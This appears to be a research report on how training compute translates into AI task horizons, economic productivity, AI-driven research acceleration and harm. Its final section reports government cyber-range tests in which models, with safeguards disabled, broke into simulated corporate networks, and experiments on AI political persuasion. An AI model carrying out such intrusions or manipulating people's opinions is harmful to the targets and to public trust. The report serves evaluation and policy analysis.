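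Actual horizons appear to rise faster. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, found a power law between horizon and training compute, although Fogelson and colleagues caution that some of the results rest on horizons inferred from benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues offer another route through their capability index, which they compared with METR's data:

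horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

This gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4, close to METR's 4 minutes, and 3 hours for GPT-5, compared with METR's 2 hours and 17 minutes. Within the Llama families, capability rose by an average of 0.168 for each unit of ln(C). Multiplying the two slopes gives an elasticity of 3.69 × 0.168 = 0.62.

| Basis of the estimate | Elasticity of horizon to compute | Horizon after ten times the compute | Compute needed to double the horizon |
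|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling law for loss | 0.15 | 1.4 times | 90 times |
| Capability index, shallowest Llama family | 0.44 | 2.8 times | 4.8 times |
| Capability index, average of three families | 0.62 | 4.2 times | 3.1 times |
| Capability index, steepest Llama family | 0.74 | 5.5 times | 2.6 times |

How much the horizon grows with compute depends as much on the conversion from capability to horizon as on how fast capability rises with compute. On the rescaled index that Epoch AI publishes, ten times the compute adds about 15 points, and Ho and colleagues' formula implies that the horizon doubles roughly every 7 points. If a doubling took only 5 points, ten times the compute would double the horizon three times, which is an eightfold increase, or an elasticity of 0.9.

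The index gives an elasticity about four times as high as the loss law does. One possible reason is that the mistakes that ruin tasks fall faster than the average error on text, as mistakes on exam answers probably do. Larger models may also repair more of their mistakes, in which case the two improvements multiply and their exponents add. If the step error rate and the share of mistakes left unrepaired both fell with an exponent of 0.154, the horizon would rise with an exponent of 0.31.

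The uneven relation between human time and difficulty also contributes a little. METR's fivefold gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons is consistent with a job that takes people ten times as long having only about five times as many chances to go wrong. That alone would raise the elasticity from 0.15 to about 0.22.

Part of the difference probably has nothing to do with compute. The Llama comparison holds training methods roughly constant, but the conversion from capability to horizon is based on models that different companies built over several years. The later models had more training in reasoning and in working as agents, which may have lengthened their horizons more than it raised their other scores. An elasticity of 0.62 would then overstate the effect of training compute, because it would include gains from better methods.

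Horizons have grown faster than the growth in training compute alone would predict, which supports a large role for methods. With compute per training run growing fourfold a year, an elasticity of 0.62 would lengthen horizons 2.4 times a year, and an elasticity of 0.15 only 1.2 times. METR's seven-month doubling works out at 3.3 times a year, and a four-month doubling at 8 times. The true elasticity for training compute alone is probably between 0.15 and 0.62, a range in which ten times the compute lengthens horizons by much less than ten times.

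### Tidy tests and untidy work

METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite right answer, and almost all of them involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. The people METR timed were skilled but new to the task, so a two-hour horizon corresponds to two hours of work by a new freelancer rather than a long-standing employee. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when their work was judged as a whole instead of checked automatically. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

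METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can use automatic checks to train models on code and mathematics, but nobody has an automatic way to check whether a research idea is good.

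Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between AI performance on tests and in the workplace is enormous. He compared horizons projected from the capability index with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At 80 per cent success, the projections for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the leading models of September 2026 he projected 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, so that estimate would be about 12 minutes.

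These ratios may exaggerate the gap, because an 80 per cent horizon is very sensitive to jobs that nobody could finish as described. If 15 per cent of requests were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 94 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall, which under the step formula would cut its horizon by a factor of almost four. If more than 20 per cent were impossible, it would have no 80 per cent horizon. Naam's comparison is still a strong reason not to read METR's hours as hours of ordinary work.

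Messy conditions may also change the *slope*, but this is less clear. If they only divided every horizon by 30, ten times the compute would still multiply the horizon by the same amount. METR found similar exponential trends at very different levels in other domains, which suggests that the slope stays about the same. Naam reports the opposite for OpenAI's internal work, where the horizon grew much more slowly than projected from June to October 2026. Four months at one company is limited evidence, but it comes from the kind of work that matters most here.

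### Whether richer developers keep their lead

In the step formula, the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the step error rate. The error rate can't fall below zero, but as it approaches zero, the horizon grows without limit. Two developers' error rates can therefore converge while their horizons move further apart.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses loss to argue for convergence. It compares a hypothetical small developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a leader who starts with the same budget but multiplies it by 3.57 each year. Each year, both get chips that deliver 1.4 times as much computing per dollar and algorithms that make each operation 2.8 times as effective. The small developer's effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods) therefore grows about fourfold a year, and the leader's about fourteenfold.

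With a loss exponent of 0.155, the leader's advantage in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. It then shrinks to about 0.09 after ten years, when the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much, and to about 0.01 after twenty. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks that need more correct exam answers in a row. They were less sure about models that learn from reinforcement learning or from their own synthetic data, since these models can go beyond the fixed body of human text that the loss measures.

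Fogelson and colleagues, who include all three of these researchers, extended this convergence from loss to bounded measures in general. They also showed that an unbounded measure may or may not converge, and that the dividing line is log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

Suppose one developer's compute grows as a^t and a richer one's as b^t, where t is time in years. The logarithms are t × ln a and t × ln b, so the gap between them keeps widening. Taking logarithms again gives ln t + ln(ln a) and ln t + ln(ln b). Both include the same ln t, so the gap is constant, at about 0.64 for fourfold and fourteenfold annual growth. Under a mild condition that rules out erratic curves, the gap closes on measures that grow more slowly than log log C, where C is compute, and persists on those that grow at least as fast. Task horizon grows as a power of compute, which is far faster than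 log log C, so the richer developer's lead in hours keeps increasing.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers who both use coding agents. One has to check the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible within that interval. The other wants to hand over the longest job the agent can finish with a tolerable risk of failure. Because accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, the first engineer will eventually see little reason to pay for the leading model, while the second will keep finding that it can handle longer jobs.

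They also plotted a stylised version using METR's seven-month doubling, with a frontier developer and a fixed-budget developer starting level at GPT-4 in March 2023. Their assumptions give these results:

| Years after GPT-4 | Success on one-hour tasks, frontier | Success on one-hour tasks, fixed budget | Horizon, frontier | Horizon, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89 per cent | 56 per cent | 11 hours | 1.3 hours |
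| 10 | 99.97 per cent | 97 per cent | 14,000 hours | 67 hours |

The gap in success on one-hour tasks shrinks from 33 percentage points to under 3, while the gap in horizon grows from about 10 hours to about 14,000 hours. Fogelson and colleagues don't offer these numbers as a forecast, and real horizons have already doubled faster than every seven months. Still, both pairs of columns describe the same two developers on the same trend.

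Limits on a rival's compute would therefore affect some abilities differently from others. If a country needs a model that can do one fixed job reliably, restricting its supply of chips delays that model but doesn't prevent it. Models trained with less compute should likewise eventually manage a dangerous job of fixed length. If the advantage comes from taking on ever longer jobs, restricting compute can preserve a lead for as long as the difference in growth rates lasts.

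These results are about the long run. The leader's advantage on a bounded measure usually rises before it falls, so the gap may look permanent for years. Small developers will also catch up more slowly if leading companies keep their best methods secret, because the argument depends on methods spreading. Some rewards also depend only on rank. If a contract goes to whichever model scores highest, a leader with 99.9 per cent accuracy can win it every time against a rival with 99.8 per cent.

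## Economic output and AI research: bottlenecks and feedback

Completing a task adds little output if something else holds up the result. A company that gets a program written in an hour instead of a week gains little if it then takes three months to approve and install it. The output people get from AI therefore depends on the tasks it can't yet do. The same applies to AI research, where the output is a better model.

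### When every task has to be done

Suppose one person does all the tasks in a job, one after another, and AI takes over tasks that make up a share s of the working time. If AI does them instantly and at no cost, the person needs only 1 − s of the original time, so the job gets faster by a factor of:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster extra processors will make a program when part of it can't be split among them.

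| Share of the job automated | Human work left in a 100-hour job | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 90 hours | 1.1 times |
| 50 per cent | 50 hours | 2 times |
| 90 per cent | 10 hours | 10 times |
| 99 per cent | 1 hour | 100 times |

Early gains are small because the human part still takes most of the time. An AI that does a tenth of a job makes it at most 11 per cent faster. Later gains are much larger: going from 50 to 51 per cent automated raises output by 2 per cent, while going from 98 to 99 per cent doubles it. The speed-up has no upper limit as the human share approaches zero, just as the length of tasks an AI can complete has no upper limit as its error rate per step approaches zero.

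Real automation takes time and needs supervision. If AI does 90 per cent of a job at ten times human speed and a person does the rest, the job takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the original time, so the speed-up is about 5.3 instead of 10. Checking the AI's work reduces the speed-up just as much if it takes as long as doing the remaining 10 per cent. The formula also applies only if the person can fill the saved time with more jobs. A translator who works twice as fast but has no more texts to translate produces no more than before.

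### Weak links in the economy

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) applies similar reasoning to whole economies. Each of us has about 100 million times as many transistors on our desktop as people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix quickly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls tasks like that decision weak links, because they limit output as the weakest link limits the strength of a chain.

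How tightly they limit it depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ (and unrelated to the logistic function above). It measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, nothing can make up for a missing task. At one or above, unlimited output of some tasks is enough to make total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy's costs:

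gain in output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2 per cent of American GDP. Infinitely productive software would raise GDP by less than 1 per cent if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer, by 2 per cent if it is 0.5, and by 6 per cent if it is 0.75. They put cognitive work at a third of GDP. Making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by just under a fifth with σ at 0.3, by 50 per cent at 0.5, and by 238 per cent at 0.75. The gain from cognitive work therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for an economy with advanced AI.

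The gain also depends on what happens to the workers whose tasks are automated. Jones and Tonetti's calculation holds the output of the remaining tasks constant, as if the programmers stopped working. If the freed workers and equipment could all move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, output would rise by a further factor of 1 / (1 − s). At σ = 0.3, the gain from automating cognitive work would then be nearly 80 per cent instead of just under 20. The formula for a single job assumes that labour can shift between tasks in this way, because the same person does all of them. Across an economy, this shift takes years of retraining and may not happen at all.

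Jones and Tonetti also simulate the coming decades, letting automation speed up the production of ideas as well as goods. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, American growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent above its old trend. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and every task can eventually be automated, income becomes infinite, but only after more than thirty years, around 2060.

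These simulations rely on an unusual measure of past automation, which Jones and Tonetti made by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool how many tasks each industry had automated over the decades. From its answers, they estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's figure, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The weak-link argument would still hold, but the dates in the simulations might be wrong.

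Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) concludes from Jones's reasoning that AI will boost growth only slightly for some time. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues, by contrast, that the economy could grow enormously before it reaches a bottleneck. In the simple formula, automating 90 per cent of the work multiplies output by ten. If that took twenty years, growth would average about 12 per cent a year, several times anything the United States has sustained, although a tenth of the work would still need people. Weak links limit output at each level of automation, so the rate of growth depends on how fast automation spreads.

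### Jobs where quality multiplies

The discussion so far has treated each task as either done or not done. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) consider jobs in which the quality of every task matters. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In their model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one poor task spoils good work on the rest. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that machines don't do.

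Suppose a job has five tasks, a worker does each at a quality of 0.8, and the quality of the job is the product of the task qualities, 0.8^5, or 0.33. A machine then takes over one task at the same quality of 0.8. The worker now has a quarter more time for each of the other four tasks and raises their quality to 0.85. The quality of the job rises to 0.42, although the machine is no better at its task than the worker was. Even a machine with a quality of 0.7 would raise the quality of the job to 0.37.

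Automating a task is worth more when the rest of the job is done well, so a firm may find it profitable to automate two tasks together but not either one alone. Adoption can therefore jump even though AI improves smoothly. Wages can also rise, because the tasks people still do become more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual forecasts, which add up how exposed each task is to AI, overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another.

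The order of the tasks matters too. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), firms use AI mostly for unbroken runs of steps and use it less in jobs where the steps it could do are scattered. One likely reason is that handing work over takes time and effort. A person has to pick up the work five times if AI can do every second step of a ten-step job, but only once if it can do five steps in a row. A small gain in capability that lets AI do the missing step between two runs could then save far more time than that step used to take.

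### How much faster professionals work

Few experiments connect training compute directly to people's work. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) gave 300 professional translators short texts to translate from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, and randomly assigned each translator to one of 13 language models or to no AI. Access to a model cut the average time per text from about 10 minutes to 7. Among translators with a model, a tenfold increase in training compute cut the time by 12.3 per cent, raised the grade by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, and raised earnings per minute, including quality bonuses, by 16.1 per cent. Slower translators saved about four times as much time as faster ones.

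Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, repeated the exercise with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, whose tasks took around 26 minutes. Access to any model raised their basic earnings per minute by 81 per cent. Ten times the compute cut task time by only about 6 per cent, and that estimate is imprecise. If compute made no difference, chance would produce an effect at least that large about three times in ten.

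| | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved with ten times the compute | 12.3 per cent | about 6 per cent |
| Elasticity of speed to compute | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Tenfold increases needed to double speed | about 5 | about 11 |

These elasticities are far lower than those for task length, which range from 0.15 to 0.62. A person working with a chatbot still has to read the instructions, write the request, check the answer and put it into the required form, and a better model does little to shorten these steps.

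Merali also had experts grade the models' own output. On analytical tasks, ten times the compute raised the AI's grade by half a point out of seven, and the best models averaged more than 6, compared with 3.5 for people working alone. But people using the models scored about 4.35 whichever model they had, because they improved the weak models' drafts but made the strong models' drafts worse. A grade of 5 doubled their pay, so participants with the strongest models would usually have earned more by submitting the AI's answer unchanged, but they evidently couldn't tell that it was better than theirs.

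The translators did produce better work with larger models, so human involvement doesn't always cancel the gains. Merali's professionals also used a plain chat window with limited tools, which probably explains why AI helped them little with tasks such as making charts in a spreadsheet and emailing them. Both experiments measure compute's effect on assisted work, so they provide little evidence about agents that do the job alone.

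Merali extrapolates from the second experiment to a 20 per cent rise in American productivity over ten years, but this looks too high. He adapts a formula by the economist Daron Acemoglu that multiplies the share of work AI can affect, labour's share of costs and the labour cost saved on each task. For the labour cost saved, he uses the increase in speed, 175 per cent, but a saving cannot exceed 100 per cent. A task done 175 per cent faster takes 36 per cent of the original time, so it saves 64 per cent of its labour cost. Using 64 per cent in the formula gives a productivity rise of about 7 per cent.

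### Paid projects and company revenue

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and web design. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total. Human judges compare each result with the work of a paid professional, and a project counts as automated only if the AI's version is at least as good.

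When the index appeared in 2025, the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of projects. Eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 16.1 per cent, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3 per cent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* attributes part of the improvement to better supporting software, and the figures don't show how much came from training compute.

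The score gives no credit for partial success, so it is a poor measure of how useful the other 84 per cent of results were. A nearly finished animation, for example, might save a freelancer several days. The index also samples projects that suit online freelancing, which a client can describe in a brief and receive as a file. Much of the work in ordinary jobs can't be assigned and delivered that way.

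GDPval, an OpenAI test covering 44 occupations, uses smaller and better-specified tasks, and models did well on it sooner. GPT-4o, released in 2024, equalled or beat professionals on 13.7 per cent of its tasks, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. Fable 5 later scored close to that on whole freelance projects. OpenAI acknowledges that GDPval leaves out interactive work, in which a client changes the request or a colleague has to supply something.

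Revenue measures what customers will pay for AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, with Anthropic's growing faster, while the training compute of leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. Dividing the logarithm of revenue growth by the logarithm of compute growth gives an apparent elasticity of about 0.7 to 0.8. Better methods, new products and more customers also raised revenue over the same years, so this figure does not isolate the effect of compute.

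If each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing every year, a fourfold annual rise in compute makes a training run cost 2.9 times as much, which is about as fast as revenue has grown. That doesn't show that the spending pays for itself, since investors rather than customers have financed most of it. Revenue also doesn't measure the full benefit. In an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, researchers asked people how much money they would want to give up AI chatbots, and the total was far more than the companies earn.

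### Ability and adoption

Most firms have seen much smaller effects than the experiments suggest. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, also cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

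Slow adoption is probably an important explanation, because a firm has to buy the software, decide who answers for its mistakes, and rearrange jobs around it. But bottlenecks would keep the effect small even in firms that adopted AI fully. If a worker uses AI for a tenth of the job and does that part 81 per cent faster, the whole job gets about 5 per cent faster. An executive could easily miss a gain that small among everything else that changes in three years.

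The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If slow adoption is the obstacle, output could keep rising for years after models stopped improving, as firms learned to use what they had. If models lack needed capabilities, output should rise with the next model, and rise more as fewer human tasks remain. Merali's experiments removed most of the adoption problem by giving people a model, training them to use it and paying them for results. The effect of additional compute was still small, so slow adoption can't be the whole explanation, at least for assisted work.

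### When AI improves AI

AI companies use their models to develop better models, so AI research is the one kind of work whose automation directly improves AI capability. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to the company's research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. They measure algorithms by their efficiency, which doubles when a new method reaches the same capability with half the training compute. Research effort combines human researchers, AI models working as researchers, and the computers both use for experiments.

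The strength of the loop is the product of its elasticities, just as in a chain that doesn't return to its start. Progress speeds itself up if:

return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

If a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms leads to more than 1 per cent of further improvement, progress accelerates even if a company hires nobody and buys no more chips. If it leads to less than 1 per cent, each round of improvement adds less than the last.

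The return to research accounts for good ideas getting harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of one. They measure the gain in capability with the rescaled capability index, which rises by about 6.5 points per unit of the logarithm of compute, and they assume that doubling efficiency raises capability as much as doubling compute. The condition then holds if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

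The actual gain appears to have been smaller. Engineers at Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points over the preceding period. Taken at face value, that is about 9 per cent per point, which puts the product at 0.56, well below one. With constant elasticities, a loop of that strength would still turn each 1 per cent of algorithmic progress from other sources into 1 / (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 per cent, once the repeated rounds were added up.

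Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4 per cent per point. Coding is also only part of research. If the engineers' tasks made up half of research effort, doing them four times as fast would make research as a whole 1.6 times as fast, or about 3 per cent per point.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent surge. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, the current figure would be 15 per cent, which is at the threshold. Some evidence suggests a surge. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing what to do next in a project. Its 2025 models did better half the time, and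 Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did better 64 per cent of the time. When Cunningham and colleagues published their estimate in September 2026, the loop was probably still too weak to sustain itself, but it was getting stronger.

### Cheaper researchers or broader ones

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of AI progress that a single measure of capability mixes together. Greater capability lets AI do a larger share of research tasks, while greater efficiency lets it do more of the same tasks on the same chips. Efficiency here concerns the inference compute used to run AI researchers, not the training compute used to make them.

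Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and every task is essential. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, the 1 / (1 − s) formula gives a maximum output equal to that of 1,000 researchers. But if the company's chips can run AI workers equal to only 100 people, it has the labour of only 200 researchers to spread over all the tasks. Now suppose the chips can run the equivalent of 10,000 people, but AI can do only half the tasks. The humans can concentrate on the other half and support twice their former output, so the company again produces as much as 200 researchers. The first company would produce more if its AI took less computing power to run, but not if its AI could do more tasks. The reverse is true of the second company.

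Tadepalli shows that progress can accelerate without limit on fixed chips and staff only if efficiency and breadth both improve fast enough to outrun the growing difficulty of finding ideas. His central estimates are that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio of these growth rates is 1.07, and anything above 1 is enough. For breadth, the ratio is 3.45. He then drew values for the uncertain inputs 200,000 times. Breadth improved fast enough in 85 per cent of the draws, efficiency in 56 per cent, and both in 49 per cent. He warns against reading the last figure as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the inputs he chose.

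The estimate for breadth is probably too optimistic. Tadepalli infers it from METR's task horizon, assuming that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer. Given METR's task lengths, each doubling of the horizon would then automate 60 per cent of the remaining human work. But models consistently fail at some short tasks and still do badly at research that requires judgment. People may therefore still have to judge ideas, even as models' coding horizons grow.

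Efficiency is even less certain. Estimates of its growth in Tadepalli's sources range from about 10 to 220 per cent a year, and learning the true rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. Efficiency is also hard to measure. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on a separate set of coding tasks Astra cost about 15 per cent more per task than a predecessor.

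The effect of *training* compute on research is also uncertain in this model. Ten times the compute probably lengthens an AI model's horizon by 1.4 to 4.2 times, which on Tadepalli's figures would divide the human share of research by about 1.6 to 6.5. If every task is essential, the most that the same researchers could achieve with unlimited AI workers rises by that same factor, less than the tenfold increase in compute. With his central value for σ of 0.61, which lets plenty of one task partly make up for a shortage of another, that limit rises between 3 and 120 times. Whether returns to compute in AI research are diminishing or increasing may therefore depend less on the AI models than on how far research tasks can substitute for each other.

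### The case for a compute bottleneck

Tadepalli leaves out experiments, which may be the tightest constraint. Researchers test an idea mainly by training models with it, and most of those models are never released. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on final training runs. If AI researchers produced ten times as many ideas but the company had the same number of chips, most of the ideas would have to wait to be tested.

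Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a rough sense of how much this could matter. Researchers' salaries have made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If AI made research labour unlimited and free while compute stayed fixed, research effort would rise by just under 20 per cent with σ at 0.3, by 50 per cent with σ at 0.5, and by 238 per cent with σ at 0.75. The last would be a large acceleration, but none of these is an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues found only one study of how well labour can replace experimental compute, and it was inconclusive.

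Algorithmic improvements may also need large training runs to be useful. Work by Gundlach and others suggests that algorithmic progress has been about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. If so, a company that stopped adding training compute would soon run out of improvements it could use. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may instead have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected to have ever more compute. With a fixed supply, they might have found different methods.

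AI could ease the compute bottleneck by choosing experiments better, stopping failed ones earlier, or predicting large results from small runs. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, unless researchers have to keep testing at the scale of the newest models. Companies will also keep buying chips, whose total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year, though local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The bottleneck is therefore a good argument against runaway progress within weeks on existing hardware, but a much weaker one against several years of faster progress while the supply of chips grows. It is also why some proposals would limit research compute by law.

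Faster AI research need not mean faster economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output in general. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the feedback loop in AI research to continue. The researchers expect any acceleration to come first in work that a computer can check, such as programming, mathematics and parts of chemistry, while messier work changes slowly. Even within AI research, progress could come in spurts. If half of a training run's compute goes to a process that AI can't improve, perfecting the other half only doubles efficiency. Further gains then require a way to improve that process.

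## How capability gains turn into harm

An employer gets less from AI when people and procedures hold up the rest of the work. Attackers have bottlenecks too, but the people they attack create many of those on purpose. A simple formula keeps the parts separate:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success × (1 − share prevented)

The chance of success is how likely an attempt would be to succeed without the defences in question, and the share prevented is the proportion of the resulting damage that those defences stop. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts, a tenth would succeed without the defences, and each success would cost the victim $50,000. The total damage would be $5 million, and defences that prevent 90 per cent of it would leave $500,000.

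### When a small gain matters

Because the terms multiply, the effect of a change depends on where it starts. Each change below is two percentage points:

| Change | Effect on expected harm |
|---|---|
| Chance of success rises from 1 to 3 per cent | 3 times |
| Chance of success rises from 90 to 92 per cent | 1.02 times |
| Share prevented falls from 99 to 97 per cent | 3 times |
| Share prevented falls from 50 to 48 per cent | 1.04 times |

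A better model can also increase the number of attempts. A criminal motivated by money will try only if the chance of success times the payoff exceeds the cost of trying. If a success pays $10,000 and an attempt costs $500, attempts are profitable only above a 5 per cent chance of success. A model that raises the chance from 1 to 4 per cent might not lead to any attempts, while the next one, at 6 per cent, makes it worth attacking every target the criminal can find. Cheaper attempts have the same effect, because at $50 each the break-even chance falls to 0.5 per cent.

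Unintended harm follows the same arithmetic. Fogelson and colleagues write the expected harm from a misbehaving model as ε × r^t, where ε is the share of test tasks on which it misbehaves, r is the factor by which the damage one incident can do grows each year, and t is time in years. If ε halves every year while the damage triples, expected harm grows by half each year, even though test results steadily improve. They offer this as an illustration and don't estimate r.

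They also distinguish harms that mostly arrive once a model passes a fixed level of ability, such as reliably reproducing a known software flaw, from harms that keep growing with ability. Examples of the second kind are the number of targets an attacker can handle at once and the speed of an attack. The four cases below differ in how harm grows with ability and in which term of the formula AI changes most.

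### Network intrusion: a jump

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking ability on cyber ranges. These are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for its hardest range so far. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds the times and costs:

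| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI had left a weak route for models to find on its earlier ranges, but not on this one. Both Astra models still found their own way in by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its ranges before.

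The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that normally make them refuse such work. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the range had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding, so the test can't show whether a model could avoid detection or do lasting damage. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details but started roughly where an intruder would be after gaining a foothold.

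Other conditions made the task harder. The models had no internet access, and the range lacked the cloud systems and real users that give intruders extra ways into most companies. AISI regards the results as a lower bound on what the models can do, and notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

The change from never to always doesn't mean the underlying ability grew as much. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on tests that include many separate problems. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, success rose from 14 to 63 per cent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 on medium ones and from 17 to 39 on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category. On CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks, the average rose from 27 to 59 per cent. Outside the top category, Astra's success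 rates were about two to four and a half times Sol's, which is a large gain for one new model.

An earlier range, The Last Ones, shows how gradual improvement can look abrupt. It simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI found that the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, averaged 22 and became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. Counting only finished attacks would have shown no progress before Mythos Preview. As with the disputed sudden abilities, giving partial credit reveals the earlier progress.

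Zero Energy is also a single network. Eleven successes in eleven runs are consistent with a true success rate of about 76 per cent or more on that network, but they are weak evidence of how a model would do on a different one. The cost may matter more than the exact rate. At $168 a run, $1 million would pay for about 6,000 runs, so an attacker with unrestricted access to such a model would no longer need to hire skilled people to make more attempts.

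### Persuasion: a gradual rise

Persuasion is measured as a change in opinion, not as a single event such as a break-in. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured it in 76,977 British adults, who rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with one of 19 models. It compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

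Ten times the training compute made a model 1.59 percentage points more persuasive. Most models shifted opinion by around 10 points, so this is a gain of about 16 per cent, or an elasticity of about 0.06. The relation between compute and speed among Merali's translators was equally weak. The gain was 1.83 points among models that the researchers had given the same final training. Among models that companies had given their own final training, it was 0.32 points, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

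Post-training, the further training that follows a model's first and largest run, made more difference. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, producing the same gap would take about 160 times the compute. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to choose each reply from at least 12 candidates by predicting which would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, at least as high as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

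The small model took about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, while GPT-4o took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25, about 50 times as much. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover GPT-4o and exempt the small model, which was just as persuasive. Telling models to rely on facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive, added 2.3 points, which was more than a tenfold increase in compute added.

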